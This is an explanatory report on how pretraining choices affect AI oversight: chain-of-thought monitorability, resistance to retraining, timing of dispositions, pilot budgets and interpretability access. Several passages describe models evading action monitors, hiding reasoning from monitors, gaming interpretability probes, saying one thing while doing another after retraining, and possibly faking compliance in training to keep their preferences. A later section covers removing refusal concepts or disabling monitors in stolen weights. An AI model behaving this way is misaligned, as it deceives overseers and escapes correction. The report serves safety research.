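- **Reasoning without text.** Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.
- **Control over the text.** Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still had trouble keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models do this without instructions.
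- **Monitoring actions alone.** In the weakest of several simulated environments, Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model tested with its safeguards off, got past its restrictions unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of all runs.

The last test matters because watching a model's actions is the obvious fallback if its reasoning becomes unreadable. The monitor caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

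### Separating architecture from training

These tests compare finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't show what caused the decline. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied the possible causes separately in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Some architectural changes improved models' ability to reason without text, and so did lower perplexity, which means that a pretrained model predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could give models more control over what they write.

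The perplexity result creates a problem for designers because pretraining is meant to lower prediction error. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also finds a strong correlation between lower perplexity in a base model and greater ability in its fine-tuned versions to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Opaque depth limits how many steps a model can take between tokens, but a better-trained model may use those steps more effectively. An ordinary transformer can therefore become harder to monitor even if its architecture stays the same.

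Post-training can also undermine oversight without changing the depth. Ordinary reinforcement learning can make the text illegible, but Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure to ignore this so that a developer can calculate depth before training begins. They also warn that a shallow model might inherit some of the dangers of a deeper model if it is trained on that model's outputs.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that post-training can also improve monitorability, both in models whose reasoning had become less informative and in models whose reasoning had not. It leaves open how well those gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. However, such training would not make a deep model need to write out its reasoning.

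The cause of Astra's decline is disputed. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* linked it to a technique that improved performance, and other accounts describe the model as a looped transformer. OpenAI disputes the report and says it did not intend the model to write less of its reasoning, according to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which asked developers to weigh such effects, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

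Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. That is far less than the hundredfold increase in the looping example. Minutes and depth are different scales, so the jump from 6 to 40 minutes can't show how much of the change came from architecture.

### What it costs to keep reasoning in text

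A developer could set a maximum opaque depth as a design requirement and check that the architecture meets it before training begins. The limit should apply to every configuration in use, because an operator may be able to run a looped model for more loops than its developer tested.

A developer who rejects deeper designs gives up some performance. Wang and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the extra training compute needed to make up for it. In one of their stable training schedules, 75% of batches went through the network once, 22% twice and 3% three times, an average of 1.28 passes. If an ordinary model needs 1.5 times as many tokens to match the result, it needs 1.5 / 1.28, or about 1.17, times the training compute. Longer written reasoning would also increase the compute used for each answer after release.

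An extra 17% is far less than the hundredfold increase for sparse weights. But the 17% estimate comes from models with 1 billion parameters, and the gap could widen at larger scale or on tasks that benefit more from hidden reasoning.

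## Keeping the model open to later retraining

An overseer who finds a fault in a model's written reasoning or activations will usually try to correct it with further training. The correction has to change the behaviour without damaging the model's other abilities, and it has to survive later training. Pretraining choices affect how well a correction meets these two requirements.

### Why a model might revert to its pretraining

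*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) argues that language models are elastic, meaning that after a little further training they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The argument treats a model as a compression program, because text that the model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A token given a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one given a probability of 1/8 takes 3. Training a model to predict several datasets therefore amounts to compressing them together, and a model with limited capacity does best by prioritising the largest.

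Suppose a developer pretrains a model on a large dataset D₁, aligns it on a much smaller one, D₂, and then someone adds a little unrelated training. According to the paper's theorem, the model gets worse at compressing both datasets, by amounts inversely proportional to their sizes:

|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here Δ is the loss of compression on each dataset. The team compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further under the same pull. Olmo 3 had 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130. The post-training data would then lose about 130 times as much compression as the pretraining data, up to a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. But the theorem assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence, and the order could matter a great deal.

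The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more examples in the first round started the second with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline then slowed, which the team takes as a sign that the models had returned close to their pretrained behaviour.

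The drop was faster in larger models (Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (TinyLlama checkpoints at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens). If this pattern continues, a correction made with a small dataset would be least durable in the largest models.

A further experiment tested whether moving towards the pretrained state is easier than moving away from it. The team trained successive checkpoints from a fine-tuning run on each other's answers. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though in one case the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). The later checkpoint had already passed through the earlier state, which may explain part of the difference.

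### Longer pretraining and fragile weights

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, a checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of responses to instructions, and about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

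The team did not see this damage in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for the small model, so the larger models may not have reached the point where the damage starts.

The proposed cause is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. When the team added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, predictions worsened more in the models with more pretraining. At first, the gains from further pretraining outweigh the harm from this added sensitivity. Later the harm is greater, so further pretraining makes the model worse after noise is added.

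The paper works this out exactly for a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives the noise something new to damage. With d inputs and noise of size γ, the net change is:

change in loss = 2dγ²σ − σ²

If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, then 2dγ² is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 lowers the loss by 0.24, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06, so the weak features that are learned last increase the loss.

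Fine-tuning changes an overtrained model's weights easily but damages more of what the model knew, so "harder to fine-tune" is slightly misleading. This damage could also explain the TinyLlama result. A model with more pretraining might lose its safety training faster because each update disturbs it more, even if it has no particular tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues' experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

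*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) questions whether the number of tokens is the main cause. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, the size of each training step, towards the end of pretraining. In two models trained at a constant rate for most of the run, sensitivity to noise stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

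This evidence is correlational, as its authors acknowledge. The number of tokens probably matters too. Springer and colleagues also pretrained small models from scratch, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and sensitivity still grew with the amount of text.

### Making later updates less damaging

If sensitivity is the problem, a developer can try to reduce it during pretraining. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for how much fine-tuning raises the loss on pretraining text:

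forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upward in the direction the weights move. If the weights move a distance of 2 and the curvature is 0.1, the loss rises by 0.2, and halving the curvature would halve that rise.

Their main method, sharpness-aware minimisation, steers training toward flat regions of the loss landscape. At each step, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This doubles the compute per step, so the team used it only for 50 billion tokens of mid-training, on a 1-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on 4 trillion, which added about 1% to the total compute.

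The resulting model scored 42.9 on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for ordinary mid-training. But it lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the ordinary model after fine-tuning on mathematics to the same loss, and 35% less after instruction tuning. It had no advantage after fine-tuning on a music dataset, and the team could not explain why.

In models with 60 million parameters, higher learning rates and a shorter final decay had similar benefits. The pretrained model performed best when the decay took up 20% of training, but later fine-tuning worked best after a decay of 5%, the shortest the team tried. A developer who tunes pretraining only for the lowest loss may therefore get a model that is harder to correct cleanly.

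Developers can avoid some of the damage from overtraining without changing pretraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that overtraining did less harm when fine-tuning shifted gradually from the pretraining objective to the new one, or included some pretraining text. Rofin and colleagues recommend using the smallest learning rate at which the model still learns the new task.

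All these studies measure how well a model keeps its general abilities. A flatter model may also keep a bad disposition from pretraining, but none of them tested that.

### Does it matter when a disposition is taught?

Tice and colleagues added the documents about AI behaviour to pretraining to try to give a model a disposition before post-training begins. Adding the same kind of documents later might work just as well, which would make the early ones unnecessary. The team tested this by adding documents only during mid-training, or only in a further stage of 1 billion tokens after it. Both late versions used about a tenth as many document tokens as the version that added them throughout. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model chose the bad action.

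| AI behaviour in the added documents | When added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added documents | | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Good | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good | Mid-training only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good | After mid-training | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Bad | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad | Mid-training only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad | After mid-training | 73.5% | 45.7% |

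The objection is largely right for this study. Adding good documents at the very end gave a rate of 15.2%, only 2 points worse than adding them throughout, and that gap is little more than the variation between wordings of the prompt. When the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the two rates were 9.4% and 9.3%. The late versions also lost only about half as much general ability as the model with good documents throughout. But timing had no simple effect, since the same number of good documents was much less effective in mid-training than after it.

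These documents described situations like those in the test. The improvement carried over to the questions with no matching documents, but stories about kind AIs in ordinary settings helped far less. The team suggests that the documents' similarity to the test may be the main reason for the difference, so the models may have learned something narrower than a general disposition to behave well.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reached a different conclusion about timing. It added reflections to about 10% of the training documents, evaluating their content against a written set of values. One version of the model was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in the final stage. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in training, the early version chose the risky option less often than the late one. The gap grew from about 4 percentage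 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion. Late reflections worked as well as early ones, or better, for resisting jailbreaks.

The early advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training examples were written in the same reflective style. Little of it remained after post-training on ordinary answers, so a developer can't count on early values surviving every kind of post-training.

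The team also continued training the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Values weakened in every model, though the early versions kept their lead. Success rates for simple jailbreaks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training did not clearly protect against this. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. This is easy for a developer to do, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

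Sam and colleagues reached a third answer, finding that with ordinary sampling, models were often most robust to later harmless fine-tuning when the safety material began 20–60% of the way through pretraining. These studies used different material and tests, so they don't establish a general rule about timing.

### When a few examples override a disposition

Some evidence from larger models suggests that a disposition learned in mid-training can be quite easy to reverse. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent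 with either following the charter or minimizing cost.

In new cases where the charter favoured a crew other than the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the cheaper crew over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. The effect was weaker in the other direction. A model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which fell to 46% when 2% of the examples were contrary.

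The 13% model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the 90% model. This is the most worrying result for an overseer, because interviewing a model may reveal little about whether retraining has changed what it does.

Reinforcement learning weakened the disposition even without contrary examples. In another model, training on the charter documents increased how often the model followed the charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew.

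Other evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI research in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear during training for reasoning. They also cite Anthropic research in which improvements could persist. Their own experiments mostly used one run per condition and a simple fictional task. They warn that developers of leading models may have better methods.

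### Persistence and correctability

A disposition that survives later training is useful if it is the right one, but harder to fix if it is wrong. A training step works the same way whether a developer is repairing the model or an attacker is tampering with it, so anything that makes the weights hard to retrain could obstruct both.

Most of the studies test only one side of this. Ji and colleagues measure how easily later training undoes fine-tuning, while Springer, Rofin, Watts and their colleagues measure the damage to other abilities. The chemistry test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* measures whether good values last, but nobody tried to correct a mistaken value in those models.

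In one of its experiments, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the written values. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles 21% as often as it did after full post-training, while an ordinary model never cited them. This suggests that a developer who wanted to drop a value would probably have to train against it, rather than just leave it out of post-training.

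Tice and colleagues come closer to testing both good and bad dispositions, since they trained some models on good documents and others on bad ones. Post-training lowered the rate of bad choices by 23–28 points in all three models trained on bad documents. In the model trained on good documents throughout, the rate rose by only 4 points. At first sight, this is the ideal combination, in which good dispositions last and bad ones can be corrected.

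The post-training was meant to make every model safer, so it pushed against only the bad dispositions. To show that good dispositions are harder to dislodge, someone would have to train equally hard against them. Even after correction, the two models given bad documents late in training did worse than the model with no added documents.

Baines and colleagues pushed dispositions in both directions, and a small number of examples had a large effect each way. This suggests that developers could correct such dispositions easily, but that others could also tamper with them easily. However, these dispositions were added in mid-training, and the examples came from the same task as the test. A disposition formed throughout pretraining might be much harder to change across all the situations where it matters.

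These studies also concern passive resistance. A capable model might recognise that it is in training and behave as its trainers want to keep its existing preferences. Tice and colleagues suggest that starting post-training with good dispositions could make this less likely, but their models were too weak to test the idea.

How much persistence a developer should want depends partly on who can retrain the model. A company that keeps its weights private can control access to training, so it can accept a model that is easy to correct. Once the weights are public, the developer loses that control, and persistence becomes more valuable. The developer can still release a corrected version but can't recall the old one.

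Teaching dispositions late in training makes mistakes easier to correct. If the training documents turn out to encourage the wrong behaviour, a developer who has kept an earlier checkpoint can go back to it and replace them. For Tice and colleagues' models, this would mean repeating 1 billion tokens of training if the documents were added after mid-training, 50 billion if they were added during it, and all 550 billion if they were there from the start.

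## Piloting the design and judging whether it is worth its cost

Most of the evidence for these measures comes from small models, and nearly every experiment tested one measure on its own. Before a developer pays for a large run that combines several of them, it has to find out whether they still work at that size, whether they interfere with one another, and whether post-training undoes them. A pilot could go like this:

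1. Write down the access requirements and the most compute the developer will give up to meet them.
2. Train small models with and without each measure, on the same text in the same order, with at least three random seeds.
3. Train small models with all the measures together, then with all but one.
4. Put every small model through short versions of the later stages, including post-training, before running the access tests.
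5. Train the ordinary design and the combined design at several sizes, fit a curve to each, and forecast the full run.
6. During the full run, test ability and access at regular intervals, and decide beforehand which results will pause it.
7. Repeat every access test after post-training.

### Fitting curves to the small runs

Details of the pilots can easily distort the forecast in step 5. Developers usually lower the learning rate at the end of a run, but they may be tempted to skip that stage in a pilot. When Madsen and colleagues evaluated their small diffusion models with concepts before this final stage, the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.57. After it, the exponent was 0.69. With a budget 100 times as large, the best model would be 14 times as large under the first exponent and 24 times as large under the second.

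Both designs also need to be measured with the same method of estimating loss. For diffusion models, the team compared four methods on the same checkpoints and got values up to 1 nat apart, about nine times the error in its forecast for Steerling-8B. A developer can also test the fit by leaving out the largest pilots and predicting their loss. If the prediction misses by more than the gap between the two designs, the developer can't use the curves to tell how much the design raises loss.

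### Minor choices that combine badly

Step 3 is there because harmless changes can do serious damage together. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, studied this with OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7–8 billion parameters. The models had the same training data but differed in four design choices, all of which well-known model families had already made:

- sharing keys and values between attention heads
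- limiting most layers to a window of 4,096 tokens
- rescaling attention queries and keys
- pretraining on shorter stretches of text

After pretraining, the team trained each model to handle long documents and scored it on HELMET, a set of long-document tests. The limited window lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without shared keys and values, and by an average of 9 points in models with them. The best model in the pool scored 56.4, and the worst scored 29.9, which is 47% lower.

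Ordinary checks during pretraining did little to predict later HELMET scores. The average score on 16 development benchmarks explained only 17% of the variation in those scores, and pretraining loss explained 29%. A count of how many of the four choices a design included explained 67%.

The team found the problem by running the later stage early, after 140 billion tokens of pretraining. The gap persisted in two designs that the team followed to 2 trillion tokens. A developer may likewise see damage to steering or resistance to relearning only after a later stage, although long-document ability is not itself a form of oversight.

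Testing every combination of ten measures would take 1,024 designs. Training with all ten together and then leaving out one at a time takes 11 designs, and usually shows which measure to drop if the combination fails. Even that takes a lot of compute for large models, since OlmPool took about 170,000 hours on H100 chips.

### Several experiments in one run

Developers can test several measures in one training run if each changes only a little of the training text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) carried out ten experiments at once, on subjects such as memorisation, hidden triggers and mathematical reasoning, while training models with up to 2.7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the data. Five repeated earlier studies and reached the same conclusions. On 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter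 model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments.

One experiment could affect another's result. To check this beforehand, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly continued training a partly trained model, replacing about 1% of the usual text with data for one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment, and finally with all the data at once. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments. When they applied the same test to benchmarks, which they expected to be related, training on the answers to an easy science exam raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 percentage points.

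A developer could use this method to pilot labels on several unrelated subjects. It would not suit sparse weights or a concept module, which affect everything the model learns. It also would not suit a mixture with 10% toxic text. Two measures aimed at similar behaviour would need separate runs. The preliminary test starts from a partly trained model, so it could miss interactions that arise when concepts first form.

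In one of the ten experiments, a program measured every 1,000 steps how well the model knew some invented facts, then adjusted how often they appeared in later training text. A developer might use the same method to correct a run in progress when probes still detect a concept poorly, though nobody seems to have tried this.

### What Steerling-8B's pilots missed

Guide Labs tested its design choices for Steerling-8B by changing one setting at a time on models with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 20–30 billion tokens. The full pretraining run then used 320 A100 chips for about 21 days, or 161,000 chip-hours. Every 50 billion tokens, the team ran five benchmarks and four measures of interpretability.

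| Problem | What revealed it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Too many hidden tokens | Falling scores on MMLU and WinoGrande | From about halfway |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts | Rising independence loss | Final third |
| Too little mathematics and code in the data | Low scores on GSM8K and HumanEval | End of the run |
| Unreliable steering | Steering test on a late checkpoint | End of the run |

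Steerling-8B is trained to fill in hidden tokens, so the team had to decide what share of tokens to hide. In a pilot, it compared drawing that share uniformly from 5% to 95% with a schedule that raised it from around 20% to around 80%. The results were almost the same. The rising schedule had a slightly lower loss, while uniform sampling had a slightly better HellaSwag score. The team chose the rising schedule.

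In the full run, MMLU and WinoGrande scores peaked around the midpoint, when the schedule reached about 50%, and then declined. MMLU fell by roughly a quarter from its peak, to 29.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost about two thirds of its lead over guessing. Loss merely levelled off, and HellaSwag, one of the benchmarks used in the pilots, stayed near its peak.

The pilot had followed the same schedule, but its second half lasted at most 15 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion in the full run. A compressed pilot can't show what happens when a model trains for a long time at the extreme end. The difference between the two options was also tiny, so a safer rule would be to choose the less extreme option unless the other has a clear advantage.

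A later experiment supports the team's diagnosis. The team trained two copies of the final checkpoint on the same 10-billion-token mixture. MMLU rose to 41.6% in the copy trained with an even spread of hidden shares and fell to 28.0% in the copy trained with about 80% of tokens hidden, even though the latter's score on school mathematics was slightly higher. Running this comparison at the midpoint would have used less than 2% of the pretraining tokens and might have prevented much of the decline. The team had noticed the warning signs but expected some of them to go away, so it continued as planned.

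The cause of the overlap between concepts is less certain. The independence loss stayed low for two thirds of the run and then rose to about 2.7. During the rise, the schedule hid most of the tokens and the model relied increasingly on its own concept predictions instead of the true labels. Madsen and colleagues attribute the overlap to both changes, but they infer this from the timing, and no experiment separated the effects of the two.

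The pilots could hardly have caught this problem, because none of their five metrics measured the overlap. The scaling-curve runs did measure it, but they used an even spread of hidden shares, so they did not test the full run's schedule. An alarm has to respond to changes within the run, because a fixed level based on the scaling-curve runs would also have missed the problem. Their independence losses were mostly between 5 and 20 even after the final stage, so 2.7 would have looked excellent.

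The missing mathematics and code had a simpler explanation. They made up just over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens, and the regular tests included neither subject.

### Repeating the access tests

Mid-training seemed to undo much of the overlap, lowering the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55. Instruction tuning then raised it to 2.86, above its pretraining peak. The paper's text calls this a decrease, although higher values mean more overlap. The other measures stayed the same or improved slightly, so a developer who repeated only those would have missed the increase in overlap.

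A probe needs two tests after post-training. Running the old probe on the new model shows whether an existing monitor still works. Fitting a fresh probe shows whether the information can still be recovered from the model. If only the fresh probe succeeds, the developer can replace the monitor. If both fail, the developer may have to change the post-training.

### The measures side by side

The costs below are in different units because the experiments measured different things. Developers can apply the measure in the last row to a finished model.

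| Measure | Access gained | Largest test | Measured cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping 10% toxic text | Toxicity is easier to suppress | 1 billion parameters | Loss rises by 0.02 | More toxic without steering |
| Filtering hazardous text | Model lacks the knowledge | 6.9 billion | 0.8% more compute | Prompt can supply the facts |
| Labelling text | Operator can select the output | 8 billion, from scratch | Labelling adds from under 1% to about 50% | Users may select the bad kind |
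| Named concepts | Output scores split by concept | 8 billion | 4% of parameters; effect on ability unknown | Names may be inaccurate |
| Steering training | Steered text is more fluent | 8 billion | 1% of mid-training tokens | Little gain in concept strength |
| Sparse weights | Circuits that people can trace | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute | Small circuits can mislead |
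| Sparse activations | Neurons that are easier to read | Five-layer models | About 4 times the multiplications in neuron layers | Ordinary neurons may be readable enough |
| Selective masking | A subject can be deleted | 254 million | 5% of compute on general topics, 38% on related ones | Related subjects suffer |
| Removable modules (GRAM) | Subjects can be switched off | 5 billion | About 6% of compute, in small models | Missing labels weaken removal |
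| Reasoning in text | Monitors can read intermediate steps | Leading models | About 17% more compute, estimated from 1-billion-parameter models | Text can omit what matters |
| Documents about good AI behaviour | Better behaviour after post-training | 6.9 billion | Benchmark average falls from 49% to 45% | May teach something narrow |
| Flatter mid-training | Less damage from later corrections | 1 billion | About 1% more compute | May preserve bad dispositions too |
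| Moving knowledge to new experts (REX) | A subject can be deleted | 35 billion | MMLU falls from 82.4% to 77.2% | Fine-tuning restores some of it |

### A budget for a hypothetical run

Suppose a developer plans a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Training takes 8.4 × 10²² operations by the usual estimate (6 × 7 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens). The developer chooses four measures: a filter for the most hazardous biology, named concepts, removable modules for subjects with legitimate uses, and flatter mid-training.

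The small pilots cover ten designs: the ordinary model, each of the four measures alone, all four together, and each combination of three. With three seeds per design, that makes 30 runs.

| Item | Assumption | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Same share as in the 6.9-billion-parameter experiment | 0.8% |
| Concept labels | A 0.6-billion-parameter model reads all the text once | 2.9% |
| Concept module | Same number of concepts as Steerling-8B, with 4,096 activations per layer | 4.3% |
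| Removable modules | The penalty in small models holds at this size | 6.4% |
| Flatter mid-training | The last 50 billion tokens take twice the compute | 2.5% |
| 30 small pilots | 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens each | 4.3% |
| Two larger pilots | 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens each | 2.6% |
| Access tests | A guess | 1.0% |
| Total | The measures don't interact | 24.8% |

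At Steerling-8B's pretraining speed, the ordinary run would take about 200,000 A100-hours, and the extra work would add about 50,000, or 25%. If we also assume that an hour costs $2, the extra work adds $100,000 to the ordinary run's $400,000, excluding salaries. The filter, labels and pilots account for nearly 11 of the 25 percentage points, and the developer could reuse some of that work for later models.

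A developer could instead put the extra 25% into an ordinary model. If loss fell at the same rate as in Madsen and colleagues' small next-token models, this would lower it by only about 1.3%. Given these figures, a developer with a serious need for access could reasonably forgo that improvement.

However, the budget leaves out any ability the model loses because of the concept module, and nobody has measured this effect at this scale. A penalty as large as the error in Steerling-8B's loss forecast would add another 80%, more than three times the total in the table. The two larger pilots, one ordinary and one with all four measures, are therefore the most useful 2.6% in the budget. If the penalty looks large in these pilots, the developer can drop the concept module and keep the other measures.

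### Adding access after training

A design also has to do better than tools that work on an ordinary finished model without reducing its ability. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of numbers showing how small changes in one set of values affect another. The lens averages these tables over many positions in a text, but some positions add a lot of noise. An improved version groups similar activations, fits a table to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably in their tests, though they describe the work as preliminary.

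Sparse autoencoders are harder to rely on. Madsen and colleagues cite research by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders trained with different random seeds learned different features. Random versions also did as well as fully trained ones on some tests of detection and editing. If one autoencoder has no feature for deception, another trained on the same activations might have one, so the absence of a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

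A built-in concept list gives every training run the same concept names, which lets overseers compare models concept by concept. Two runs could still learn somewhat different meanings for a concept such as "sarcasm", so overseers would have to check whether the meanings match.

The laboratories with the most experience of post-hoc tools have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve and deploy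 monitors that inspect activations.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into words. If tools like it prove reliable enough for monitoring, developers will have less reason to change pretraining just to detect concepts. The case for built-in explanations would weaken less, because detecting a concept doesn't show how much it contributed to an output. The case for changing pretraining is stronger still when the goal is to remove knowledge, because the Wikipedia model relearned biology much faster after RMU, which is applied after training, than after selective masking during pretraining.

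Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes something in between, which is to use interpretability tools to control what a model learns from each example. Suppose a model trains on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. It will learn both the mathematics and the style. To separate them, a program can score each autoencoder feature by how much the example would change it:

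score = feature's activation × (feature's direction · gradient), averaged over the tokens

If the gradient is (0.4, 0.3), a mathematics feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 0.5 scores 0.2, while a pirate feature with direction (0, 1) and activation 0.8 scores 0.24. The developer could then keep the change to mathematics and block the change to style. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model learns another way to represent the style. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this, but that its current techniques work mainly on fairly simple behaviours. It expects most of the early benefit in post-training, after pretraining has formed the concepts.

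Training with an interpretability tool can also make the tool unreliable as a test, because the model may learn to change what the tool measures without changing the behaviour. To reduce hallucinations, Goodfire rewarded a model according to a probe that ran on a frozen copy of it. The company reports that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. It also suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. Developers who build access into pretraining should do the same. Steerling-8B, for example, was trained directly to minimise its concept loss, but not the mismatch between each concept's name and the words it promotes, so measuring that mismatch is the more independent test.

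### When someone else uses the access

Scan chains give attackers the same view of a chip as they give test engineers. Suppose a chip compares a secret key with its input bit by bit, storing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. An attacker enters 1010, lets the chip run for one clock pulse, switches to test mode and shifts out 0110. The first two bits differ from the input and the last two match, so the key is 1100. Real encryption mixes the bits many times, but an attacker who can stop the chip after an early round can find the key much more easily.

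Manufacturers therefore often lock the scan chain after testing. They can blow a fuse that permanently disconnects it, require a password, or make the chip erase its secrets whenever it enters test mode. Blowing the fuse is the simplest option, but it prevents engineers from using the chain to diagnose a chip that fails later.

A company that runs a model on its own servers has a comparable lock, because users can only send and receive text, and only authorised staff can read or change the activations. The lock no longer works if someone steals the weights or the company publishes them. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine and then subtract a concept that helps it refuse harmful requests, or switch off a monitor. Clear access points make this tampering easier, because the person doesn't have to find the direction that represents the concept.

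Keeping the concept names secret would help little. Anyone can multiply a concept's vector by the model's output table to see which words it promotes, and in Steerling-8B those words usually give a good idea of the name.

Removing the concept module before publication would work better. The module's three parts always add up to the original activations, so a developer could publish the network without it and the ordinary output should stay the same. The developer would keep the concept vectors for its own monitoring and steering. But outside researchers would also lose access to them, and an attacker could still use probes to look for similar directions. Nobody has tested how much work that would take.
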